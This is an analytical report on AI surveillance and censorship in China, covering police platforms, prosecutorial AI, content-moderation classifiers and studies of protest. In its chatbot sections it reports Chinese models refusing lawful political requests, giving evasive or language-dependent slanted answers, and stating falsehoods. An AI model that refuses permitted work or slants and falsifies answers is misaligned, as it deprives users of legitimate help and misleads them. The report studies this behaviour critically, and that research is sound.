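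Recent purchases suggest that the authorities are maintaining their surveillance systems. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study from the research group C4ADS, finds the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and procurement networks built to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. The study draws on more than 300,000 government and company records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records are better evidence of what the state buys than testimony from people who left years ago, but they do not show whom the systems flag.

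The legal basis for surveillance has also grown. A national law on ethnic unity, in force since mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad. The history of the IJOP gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Xinjiang's authorities relied on visitors to find out what families did at home, where street cameras cannot record what parents tell their children.

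Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims amounting to crimes against humanity. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that there were no large-scale human rights violations, that it did not target any ethnic group, and that Western countries used similar technology.

### Watching petitioners

According to a January 2020 procurement document, CETC had built a system, also called an IJOP, in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, which has a large Hui population. The system cost about 281 million yuan ($43 million). It is unclear how the police use it.

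More is known about how police elsewhere in China track people already on their lists. The Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province, have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. Kang reports that the government receives their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and phone calls, and that more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried about 20 times in recent years to travel to Beijing to petition, and men have often seized them before they could leave.

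This is a simple form of prediction. The police know who the Yangs are, where they want to go and why, so a train booking to Beijing is enough to justify an alert. They have still missed some journeys. In February 2023 the family reached the national complaints office with a letter, and police did not take them from their hotel until two days later. In 2024 Yang's wife reached the area outside the leadership compound in Beijing before men tackled her to the ground.

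Police would find it much harder to pick out a future protester who has never complained to anyone. Ryan and colleagues report that during the 2022 protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, police tracked down and visited people who had covered their faces, but police identified these people after they had protested. Chinese officials and companies have promised to predict unrest since at least 2009, when IBM told officials it could help them "prevent problems before they happen". The Yangs' case does not show that police can predict protests by people they don't already suspect.

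### Language models join the platform

In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to its city brain. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year, often mentioning risk prediction, data analysis and dispatching officers. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said their system could analyse suspects' routes and vehicle features.

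An LLM could make combined police records easier to use. A database search can find everyone who bought a train ticket to Beijing, but it is poorly suited to interpreting an officer's note that a man "seems bitter about the factory closing". An LLM could read thousands of such notes, pick out similar grievances and summarise them. It could also confuse two people with the same name or infer a plot from a few angry remarks, and a fluent summary might be harder to question than a list of matches.

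Ryan and colleagues do not test the police's claims, and they warn that agencies and vendors have reason to exaggerate. For example, a police chief who announces a DeepSeek project shows loyalty to national policy even if officers never use it.

There is firmer evidence that someone connected with the Chinese state has used an LLM for intelligence work. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had misused Claude. Anthropic could observe how its own model was used, so its account is stronger evidence than a sales claim, but it does not show that LLMs have improved ordinary police platforms.

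Prisons are trying similar tools. Fujian's prison administration says it is using DeepSeek to link inmates' personal characteristics, communications, family backgrounds and risk reports, and to predict their behavior. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial recognition roll call flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. A prisoner may have good reason to be angry, and he has no outside body to appeal to if the software flags him.

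### Advice to prosecutors in Shanghai

Shanghai's 206 System uses AI to inform decisions to arrest or detain people. In 2017 the Party commission that oversees China's police and courts asked the city to develop it, and it entered use in 2019. The technology company iFlyTek built it to combine data from police, prosecutors and courts. It helps them record and check evidence, which could protect defendants if it exposes gaps in a case. It can also advise on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is to society.

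The evidence for its use is stronger than for most of the DeepSeek announcements. Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that decisions such as detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables. These included the severity of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had admitted guilt, as well as the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. A poor suspect without a steady job could therefore look more dangerous than a rich one accused of the same crime.

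The system's predictions may be inaccurate even though officials use it. If it flags a man as dangerous and he is jailed, nobody finds out whether he would have harmed anyone had he stayed free. The cases that could prove it wrong are mostly those in which officials ignored its recommendations. Past court judgments are also of little use for correcting it, because Chinese courts convict almost every defendant. Ryan and colleagues cite official figures showing 418 acquittals in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%.

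Defendants can do little to challenge the advice. The two academics found that prosecutors disclosed only the final recommendation to defendants, not the data, the model or its accuracy.

Shanghai's prosecutors have also been developing LLMs since 2023, starting with more than 200,000 legal documents, and they added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their case-handling system recommends sentences and checks for "deviations". A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or who prefers probation when it recommends prison, must explain why and submit an approval form to a superior.

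China's Supreme People's Court says AI may only assist and will never make rulings. The prosecutor is still formally free to disagree with the system. But he can follow its advice without explaining why, while he has to sign a form if he is more lenient than it recommends.

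## How AI censors speech online

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies do most of the online censorship themselves. Software now does much of the screening, while people handle the jokes, hints and new slang that it misclassifies. Chatbots can also censor speech before it is published, by refusing to help write a post or by giving a slanted answer. Studies of readers suggest that censorship works mainly because few people bother to get around it.

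### The path of one post

Suppose the worker organising a strike posts a short video. It shows an unpaid wage slip while she describes the factory, and the caption reads "Everyone on line 4, catch a cold on Monday."

The platform first checks for banned words. Ryan and colleagues report that companies apply their lists to written text, words that software reads in images, and transcripts of speech. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that some keywords trigger censorship on WeChat only when they appear together. A platform can also compare her picture with images it has already banned. Her video contains nothing on the lists, so it passes this check.

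Next, classifiers estimate the probability that the text, picture or sound breaks a rule. Baidu, the Chinese search company, says its moderation product uses probability thresholds to block material, slow its spread or queue it for review. The choice of thresholds determines how many staff a platform needs. In an invented example, a platform might delete everything above 0.95, publish everything below 0.2 and hold the rest for a person to check. If it receives 10 million posts a day and 1% fall between the thresholds, people have to check 100,000. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each can check 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, so the platform needs about 70 reviewers a day. A classifier that left half as many posts between the thresholds would halve that number.

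The account's history matters too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, says its system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and increases penalties for repeated or serious violations. If the platform has already deleted two of the worker's posts, it could hold her video for review but publish the same video from someone with a clean record.

The platform can then delete the video, delay it, push it down the search results, or show it to only a few people. Reducing its reach may be more effective than deletion, because the worker can still see the video on her own page and, when nobody responds, may conclude that her workmates don't care. Compliance teams also watch for sudden increases in sensitive words, and can remove whole clusters of posts before people start to organise.

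If the video goes to a reviewer who recognises the call to strike, the reviewer's decision becomes a new training example. The next version of the classifier may then also catch "let's all have a fever on Tuesday". Ryan and colleagues take much of this account from the companies' own descriptions, which are better evidence of how the systems are designed than of how often they make mistakes.

### Why companies censor for the state

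Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine or close companies that fail to remove banned material. The law also covers what platforms promote. Since March 2022, a regulation has required recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", a term that usually means praise for Party policies and national achievements.

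Liability gives companies a reason to delete too much. Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability *p* of being banned. Leaving a banned post up costs the company *L* on average, in fines or trouble with the regulator, and deleting a harmless one costs it *c*, in annoyed users. Deleting is the cheaper choice if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

or equivalently if *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *c*, the company should delete anything with more than a 1% chance of being banned. Competition for users keeps *c* above zero, since a platform that deletes too much becomes dull. But users have no formal way to appeal, according to Ryan and colleagues, so a wrong deletion rarely costs a company much.

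Small forums have the same duty to censor as large platforms, but can't afford to build their own classifiers. Tencent sells them a service called Tianyu, which it also uses on WeChat, to check text, images, audio and video. Tencent's moderation tools can also check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements in workplace software. Baidu sells automated screening software and software for managing human reviewers. Customers can run the screening software on their own servers, which makes it attractive to state-linked organisations that must keep their data in China.

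Ryan and colleagues argue that the law has created a market in which companies compete to make censorship cheaper and easier. Party officials keep the power to decide what is forbidden without employing most of the people who enforce the rules. If many small sites rent their classifiers from the same few suppliers, an update by one supplier could remove a phrase from all of its customers' sites at once.

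A related industry tells officials what the public is saying. China Media Project (2025) traces it to 2007, when news spread online that brick kilns in Shanxi province had held more than 400 workers, including children, in slave-like conditions. The outrage grew faster than officials could contain it. Monitoring companies appeared the following year, and by 2013 local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients. ChinaFile's *Message Control* describes one company's response to the death in February 2020 of Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about Covid-19. The company had already been tracking mentions of his name for days, and it began drafting a report within hours of his death. *Message Control* relies mainly on about 3,100 procurement notices, according to ChinaFile's *Methodology*, so the industry has many government customers.

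### The work that still needs people

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, but that companies still need people to judge satire and coded speech. They reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a strong sense of what might become news, and many jobs included giving feedback to improve the software. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Managers more often earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan and needed to know about databases and system design.

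The job advertisements show that companies still want human reviewers, but they don't show how much of the censorship those reviewers do. A company that replaces only half the people who leave will keep advertising while its workforce shrinks.

Coded speech is hard for software to detect because the codes keep changing. Chinese engineers compared anticipating them to a game of Whac-a-Mole. A new joke works until enough people use it for a reviewer to notice. Censors already know the long-standing joke that compares Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh. When someone asked Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, to draw a "yellow bear in a red shirt", it immediately ended the conversation.

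Law considers whether censors could make up for the shortage of dissent at home by training their software on posts from X or Facebook. Studies that simulated this found that the foreign posts did not make up for the shortage, partly because people in China write about politics differently. He suggests that Chinese users of foreign platforms should write plainly, to avoid giving censors examples of coded language.

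The worker's 40 colleagues may understand the code "catch a cold", but workers at the next factory probably won't. Censorship can therefore keep a strike from spreading even if it only forces people to use private codes.

### What language models add

The leaked dataset that came to light in 2025 shows how someone instructed an LLM to look for political content. China Media Project examined part of it and found the same prompt attached to every article, instructing the model to act as an annotator for "public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories, which include sport and culture. Military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. TechCrunch found that political satire was an explicit target. Among the articles, it also found an anecdote that a list of banned words would miss, which uses the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys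 scatter" to describe how fleeting power is.

But the prompt is for sorting articles, not deleting them, and its stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring". The dataset also includes announcements from state media, which no censor would want to remove. It could belong to a service that briefs officials, like the one that tracked Li Wenliang's name. Someone could use the sorted articles to train a censorship model, but nobody has established that this was the plan. The dataset was on a Baidu server, but Baidu rents servers to all kinds of organisations, so this does not identify who built it.

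LLMs could make a bigger difference in languages that Chinese censors have struggled to read. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to profit much from building good models in their languages. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages poorly, so the state is paying to develop its own. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory wants to use them in a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics, detect the sentiment of posts and send early warnings.

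Much of the evidence is about research goals, though Ryan and colleagues say that the government is already testing some systems. In 2025, companies were still advertising for reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan. If the models become good enough, people who write in these languages will lose whatever protection the shortage of reviewers gave them.

### The rules for chatbots

A chatbot can produce forbidden text that no user wrote, so China's regulators test the models themselves. Ryan and colleagues describe the main requirements of the 2025 national standard:

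- Developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable".
- They must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass.
- They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risk categories. In a random test of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- Besides refusing nearly all forbidden questions, the model must refuse fewer than 5% of those it should answer.

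The last requirement stops a developer from passing the test with a model that refuses everything. But under the standard, a sample of 4,000 items can pass with 160 bad ones, so a model has probably learned some of what it is supposed to withhold.

Companies therefore add filters outside the model. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbot services: Baidu's, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and asked each version five times, for a total of 1,200 queries per service. They also intercepted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers. The services blocked some queries on arrival and others while searching the web or writing the answer.

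Blocking was very consistent at the first stage but much less consistent for answers. Some services sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before replacing it with an error message. In those cases, the model had answered the question and a separate filter removed the answer.

### How often chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally repeating each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology in the Chinese models cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four released before China's rules on generative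 AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the rules caused the difference, since ChatGLM also originated at a university.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an error can be an ordinary mistake or a result of censorship, but either way it misleads readers who have never heard of Liu.

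*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests differed only in the cities and the name of the government. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
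| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the request was identical except that it named a Chinese city, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels. This is strong evidence that the Chinese models treat politics in China differently. The American models were also more cautious about China, but the difference was much smaller.

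The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved mobilising other people, compared with 32.6% of those that only expressed a view. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government. They also refused 41.7% of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising. Three of the four could tell such criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time when asked to classify it, so confusing the two does not explain their refusals.

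The study did not reliably find a larger gap between Chinese and American models on harmful political requests than on other harmful requests, and the result depended heavily on which American models were included. Refusal rates can also miss answers that avoid a request without openly refusing it. These made up 23% of the models' answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

### Slanted answers and borrowed propaganda

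Ryan and colleagues compared how four Chinese models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described about 200 images, 160 of them on 12 sensitive topics and the rest controls. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images when accessed through Alibaba's own international service. The same model answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese when an American company hosted it. Most of the blocking therefore came from Alibaba's filters, but some was in the model itself and would remain wherever someone installed it.

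Alibaba's service also blocked 15% of prompts in a control group, which were mainly about protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. It apparently filtered for protests in general.

When the models did answer, their answers could depend on the language of the question. Shown a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned China's persecution of the religious group when asked in English, but warned the user to resist "cults" when asked in Simplified Chinese. In CIVICUS's interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Ryan gives another example, an Alibaba model that described people protesting about abuses in Xinjiang as "holding signs with incorrect statements".

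Models from other countries also have these problems. ChatGPT used cautious language fairly often in the image test, and *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in its answers, with differences between Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Training data is one likely cause. Fortune (2026) describes research in which Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The researchers then trained a version of Llama on just 6,400 state-scripted news items, and its answers became more favourable to Beijing. A government can therefore influence models it cannot regulate by publishing large numbers of its own articles on the Chinese-language internet.

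Restrictive models also come from outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT refused many questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some refusals in the study only meant that a model did not recognise the person.

### Which posts the censors delete

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) is the best-known study of deleted posts. The researchers downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. The share of posts deleted was 27 percentage points higher on average during bursts of discussion about events that might bring people together to act than at other times. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policies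 and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

Criticising the state made little difference to whether a post was deleted. Censors deleted about 80% of posts about events with the potential for collective action, whether the posts attacked the state or supported it. On other topics they deleted about 10%. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 set off a surge of posts and a sharp rise in deletions.

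The study is more than a decade old, and the censors' priorities may have changed since then. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot results, organising still attracts the most censorship, but the chatbots also block a good deal of plain criticism. This may be because their developers face the lopsided incentives described above. Rulers who let companies censor this broadly may learn less about what people are unhappy with.

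### What censorship does to readers

Censorship can work even when people can get around it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers who studied the deleted posts, argues that it often works through friction, making information slower or harder to find. A determined reader can install a VPN, but most people won't make the effort.

In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some of about 1,800 university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because the students seldom used it to read politically sensitive news. The researchers also temporarily encouraged some of the students with access to visit foreign news sites, and those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped. Their knowledge, political attitudes and stated plans changed,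 but they passed on little of what they had learned to other students.

The experiment suggests that censorship can last partly because people don't know what they are missing. But students in Beijing are not typical of China, and a factory worker with unpaid wages may have a stronger reason to look for news of strikes elsewhere.

Sudden censorship can increase people's access to banned information. In a 2018 study, Roberts and William Hobbs used records of millions of actions by social media users to examine what happened after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. The block led a large number of people to get VPNs so they could keep sharing photographs. The VPNs also gave them access to other blocked sites, and people who had shown little interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook and read banned Wikipedia pages.

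AI makes it easier to avoid provoking people in this way. If platforms can pick out individual posts, or quietly show them to fewer people, there is less need to block a whole service that millions use every day. Censorship by chatbots may be even harder to notice. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a banned subject lose little when a chatbot refuses to discuss it, while those who know least are most likely to be misled. When they asked DeepSeek for advice about visiting a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist who got the same response would have little reason to suspect censorship.

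### When accounts carry real names

Ablove and colleagues found that many Chinese chatbots require a phone number to open an account, and often accept only mainland numbers, which are linked to people's identity cards. A company that blocks a question can therefore find out who asked it, or help the police do so. The 2025 standard directs providers to set rules for users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts, including temporarily suspending their accounts.

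Companies already pass information to the police. Baidu says its moderation business has cooperated with them in more than 100 criminal cases, mainly involving fraud and cybercrime. Most users would probably want it to report those crimes, but the same arrangement could be used against a strike organiser. TechCrunch reports that in February 2025 OpenAI described an unidentified user, probably in China, who was using AI to find social media conversations about human rights protests against China and forward them to the government.

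Censorship and identification strengthen each other. Blocking foreign services pushes conversations onto Chinese platforms that can identify their users. People who know they can be identified write less, so the censors have fewer posts to check and the remaining critics are easier to notice. Police may sometimes learn more by leaving a post up. If the worker's video stays online for an evening, they can record the name of everyone who replies "I feel a cold coming on too."

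The worker can avoid the platform by talking to her colleagues in the canteen, but she will reach fewer people and may still pass a camera on the way there.

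## Whether surveillance reduces protest

Facial recognition probably prevents some protests in China, but people still protest. Two large studies find less unrest where the police have bought more facial recognition, and both find that cameras without it make little difference overall. Yet the *China Dissent Monitor 2025*, from the US-based rights organisation Freedom House, recorded 44% more protests and other acts of dissent in 2025 than in 2024.

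### What a marcher risks

Suppose the factory worker's strike grows into a march of 10,000 people, and one of her colleagues is deciding whether to join. He will go if

*B* > *q* × *C*

*B* is what marching is worth to him, including loyalty to his friends and a better chance of getting his wages. *q* is the chance that the police identify and punish him, and *C* is how bad the punishment would be.

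If 10,000 people march and the police can arrest 200 on the day but cannot find the rest later, each marcher's chance of punishment, *q*, is 2%. A man who values marching at 10,000 yuan and would pay 100,000 yuan to avoid the punishment faces an expected cost of 2,000 yuan, so he goes. If software can later identify 4,000 marchers from video, and the police punish all of them, *q* rises to 40% and the expected cost to 40,000 yuan. He stays at home whenever *q* is above 10%, so he does not march.

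Large crowds used to protect the people in them. If the police can make only 200 arrests, doubling the crowd halves each person's risk of arrest. Software that recognises 40% of the faces on video takes away much of that protection, because the number of people the police can identify grows with the crowd.

But the police may not be able to punish everyone they identify. If officers have time to visit only 400 of the 4,000 people the software identifies, the risk falls to 4% and the colleague marches after all. The police could reach more people with a punishment that takes less time, such as a call to their employers, but people would fear it less. The colleague also has to guess all of these numbers.

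Research by the political scientist Xu Xu suggests that digital surveillance deters political participation. Xu (2022) found this effect in experiments, a national survey, and a natural experiment created by the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Xu also argues that digital surveillance can expand quickly because it is unintrusive and so meets little resistance. But the deterrent effect may not last. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people in China follow rules more closely at first, but less so as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

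### Stopping the organisers first

Preventive repression needs to reach only the few people who would organise a protest, while deterrence acts on the thousands who might march. Dragu and Lupu (2020) use game theory in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* to examine what happens when the same technology makes it easier both to organise dissent and to prevent it.

In their worked example, a government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, *r*, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising, *p*. The government stops the group before it can mobilise with probability *r*. If that fails, the group brings the government down with probability *p*. The government therefore falls with probability

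(1 − *r*) × *p*

Effort costs the government *r*²/2*t* and the opposition *p*²/2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology, so better technology makes effort cheaper for both. Staying in power is worth 1 to the government, and bringing it down is worth 1 to the opposition. Each side then does best by choosing

*r* = *t* × *p* and *p* = *t* × (1 − *r*)

The government works harder when it expects more opposition, while the opposition does less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

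| Technology (*t*) | Government stops the group early | A group that does organise wins | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

Better technology at first makes the government more likely to fall, because the opposition gains more from it. The risk peaks when *t* is about 0.58, then declines as the government's ability to prevent groups from organising outweighs the opposition's gains. A study of established movements would find no change between the rows for 0.5 and 2, because groups that manage to organise win 40% of the time in both, even though the government's risk drops from 32% to 8%.

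Facial recognition is more one-sided than the technology in this example, since it helps the police find organisers but does little to help organisers find supporters. When technology helps only the government, the government's risk of losing power always declines, from 25% at *t* = 1 to 11% at *t* = 2. When technology helps only the opposition, as a new messaging app might, the government responds with more prevention. Dragu and Lupu conclude that governments are more likely to stay in power if they can admit technology that helps them and block technology that helps the opposition. They name China and Russia as countries with well-developed means of controlling technology at home.

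The percentages come from cost formulas chosen for simplicity, and *t* has no real-world unit, so we cannot use the model to tell whether China has passed the peak. Under much more general assumptions, better technology still leads to more preventive repression and stops more groups early. A fall in the number of protesters shot by police in human rights statistics may therefore reflect greater police restraint, or just fewer protests because of preventive repression.

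### What the police bought after unrest

The best-known test with real data is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combines records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. The unrest records come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world.

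They first asked whether the police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. They measured unrest and purchases in each prefecture, usually a city and the counties around it, and expressed changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. One standard deviation more unrest in a prefecture was followed by 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition purchases in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and departments that acquired the software later hired fewer officers.

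Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause. A wave of factory closures, for example, might lead workers to protest and officials to expand the police budget. The researchers therefore used the weather to identify unrest that arose partly by chance.

When people in many cities are angry on the same day, a thunderstorm in one city may affect whether people gather there, but it should not affect what the police buy three months later except through the unrest itself. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When the estimate used only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

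### Less unrest in protest weather

It is harder to find out whether the software reduces unrest. Simply comparing places that have more of it with places that have less would be misleading, because police buy more where there is more unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that favours unrest, and tested whether it had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition.

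Having one standard deviation more facial recognition software cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. If the weather would normally add eight incidents across a group of cities, it would add about six in similar cities with that much more of the software. The researchers estimated a reduction of about half where the police had also bought more cameras, which would leave about four incidents. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

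Facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to places that buy a lot of AI being richer or better run. A history of unrest, local leaders' chances of promotion and the number of officers the police had hired didn't explain the result either.

### How firm the finding is

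Unlike the weather, the amount of software the police own is not close to random. A prefecture that bought more might also have recruited informers or pressed employers to pay overdue wages. The checks on hospitals, past unrest and police hiring rule out some explanations of this kind, but not all.

In average weather, prefectures with more software and cameras combined had more unrest, and a reduction appeared only when the weather clearly favoured unrest. This is probably because the police buy equipment for troubled places. Even so, the study is better evidence that these tools dampen surges of unrest than that they lower its everyday level.

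The size of the effect is also uncertain. In some versions of the analysis, the main result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The 95% range around that estimate runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The weather-based figure for purchases depends partly on a random division of the data. The main results use a single division, but the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24, much closer to the 0.20 found without the weather.

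Protests make up only about a quarter of the events the study counts as unrest, and the rest are demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The count also relies on news about a country that censors news. If the police forces that buy more software also keep more incidents out of the press, the count could be lower in their areas even if unrest is not. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have not generally censored reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in how sensitive they are. The second point is more convincing, since King and colleagues found that censors were especially keen to delete posts about collective action.

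The contracts show what the police bought and from whom, but not how they used it. The researchers say their findings do not mean that AI is "(yet)" the main source of China's political stability.

### What unrest does for the industry

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines the companies. Those that won their first government contract from police in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers, so police work did not crowd out other business. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of government in a prefecture with similar unrest.

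Police contracts bring AI companies money and may also give them data to learn from. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases lead to innovation, and innovation strengthens the regime. Their evidence that purchases lead to innovation is a count of new products and major upgrades, which does not show that the police got more accurate software.

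### Two hundred metres from a camera

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China. It matched the cameras with the locations of 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was greatest where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. Cameras reduced protest in the most heavily monitored spots, but only within about 200 metres, and some protests appeared to move to places 200 to 400 metres away.

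The paper's explanation is that visible cameras make people more careful about where they stand, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. This fits the distinction between deterrence and preventive repression, but the pattern could have other causes. Facial recognition might also reduce protest across a whole city because people know the police can identify them afterwards.

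The new study's findings agree with those of *AI-tocracy*, which is encouraging because the new study covers far more protests and counts cameras differently. But both studies measure facial recognition by what officials bought. The city-level result is also only a correlation, and the paper's abstract describes it as strong but doesn't give the size of the drop in protests.

### Arrests instead of benefits

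Governments can also prevent protest by giving people less to protest about. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance makes them less willing to spend money on this. A successful protest needs committed opponents to organise it and moderates to join it. A ruler who cannot tell the two groups apart can keep many moderates at home by spending money on everyone. Surveillance lets the ruler identify the committed opponents and arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

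Xu tested this on the Golden Shield programme. Its first phase connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, while about 280 had not. Counties in the early group later spent an estimated 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. In one comparison, their security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more per county than elsewhere, while their welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less. Their spending on agriculture also grew more slowly, but there was no clear difference in education spending.

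The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu used human rights organisations' records of 4,531 political detentions to compare these places with other counties. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year. The average was 0.13, so Xu describes this as almost a doubling. By 2017 the gap had closed, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or because people had learned to avoid detection.

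The study measures spending and arrests rather than protest, and its prisoner records leave out anyone whose case never reached a human rights organisation. Some of its evidence on benefits is indirect. Xu treats lower grain and cotton output in pilot counties as a sign that the government supported farming less, but counties chosen for city cameras may have been losing farmland to buildings. The data end in 2017, so they mostly cover databases and ordinary cameras rather than modern facial recognition.

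Still, by Xu's argument, surveillance could concentrate power even if the number of protests stays the same. People who cannot vote their rulers out can get benefits from them because rulers fear unrest. If the police can remove protest organisers, rulers have less reason to offer pensions or hospital beds to everyone else.

### Counting protests that censors delete

Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor to support their claim that dissent has kept rising. The monitor's figures supported this claim until the end of 2025 but have since dropped sharply.

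| Period | Events recorded | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,392 | up 45% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | up 8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | down 45% |

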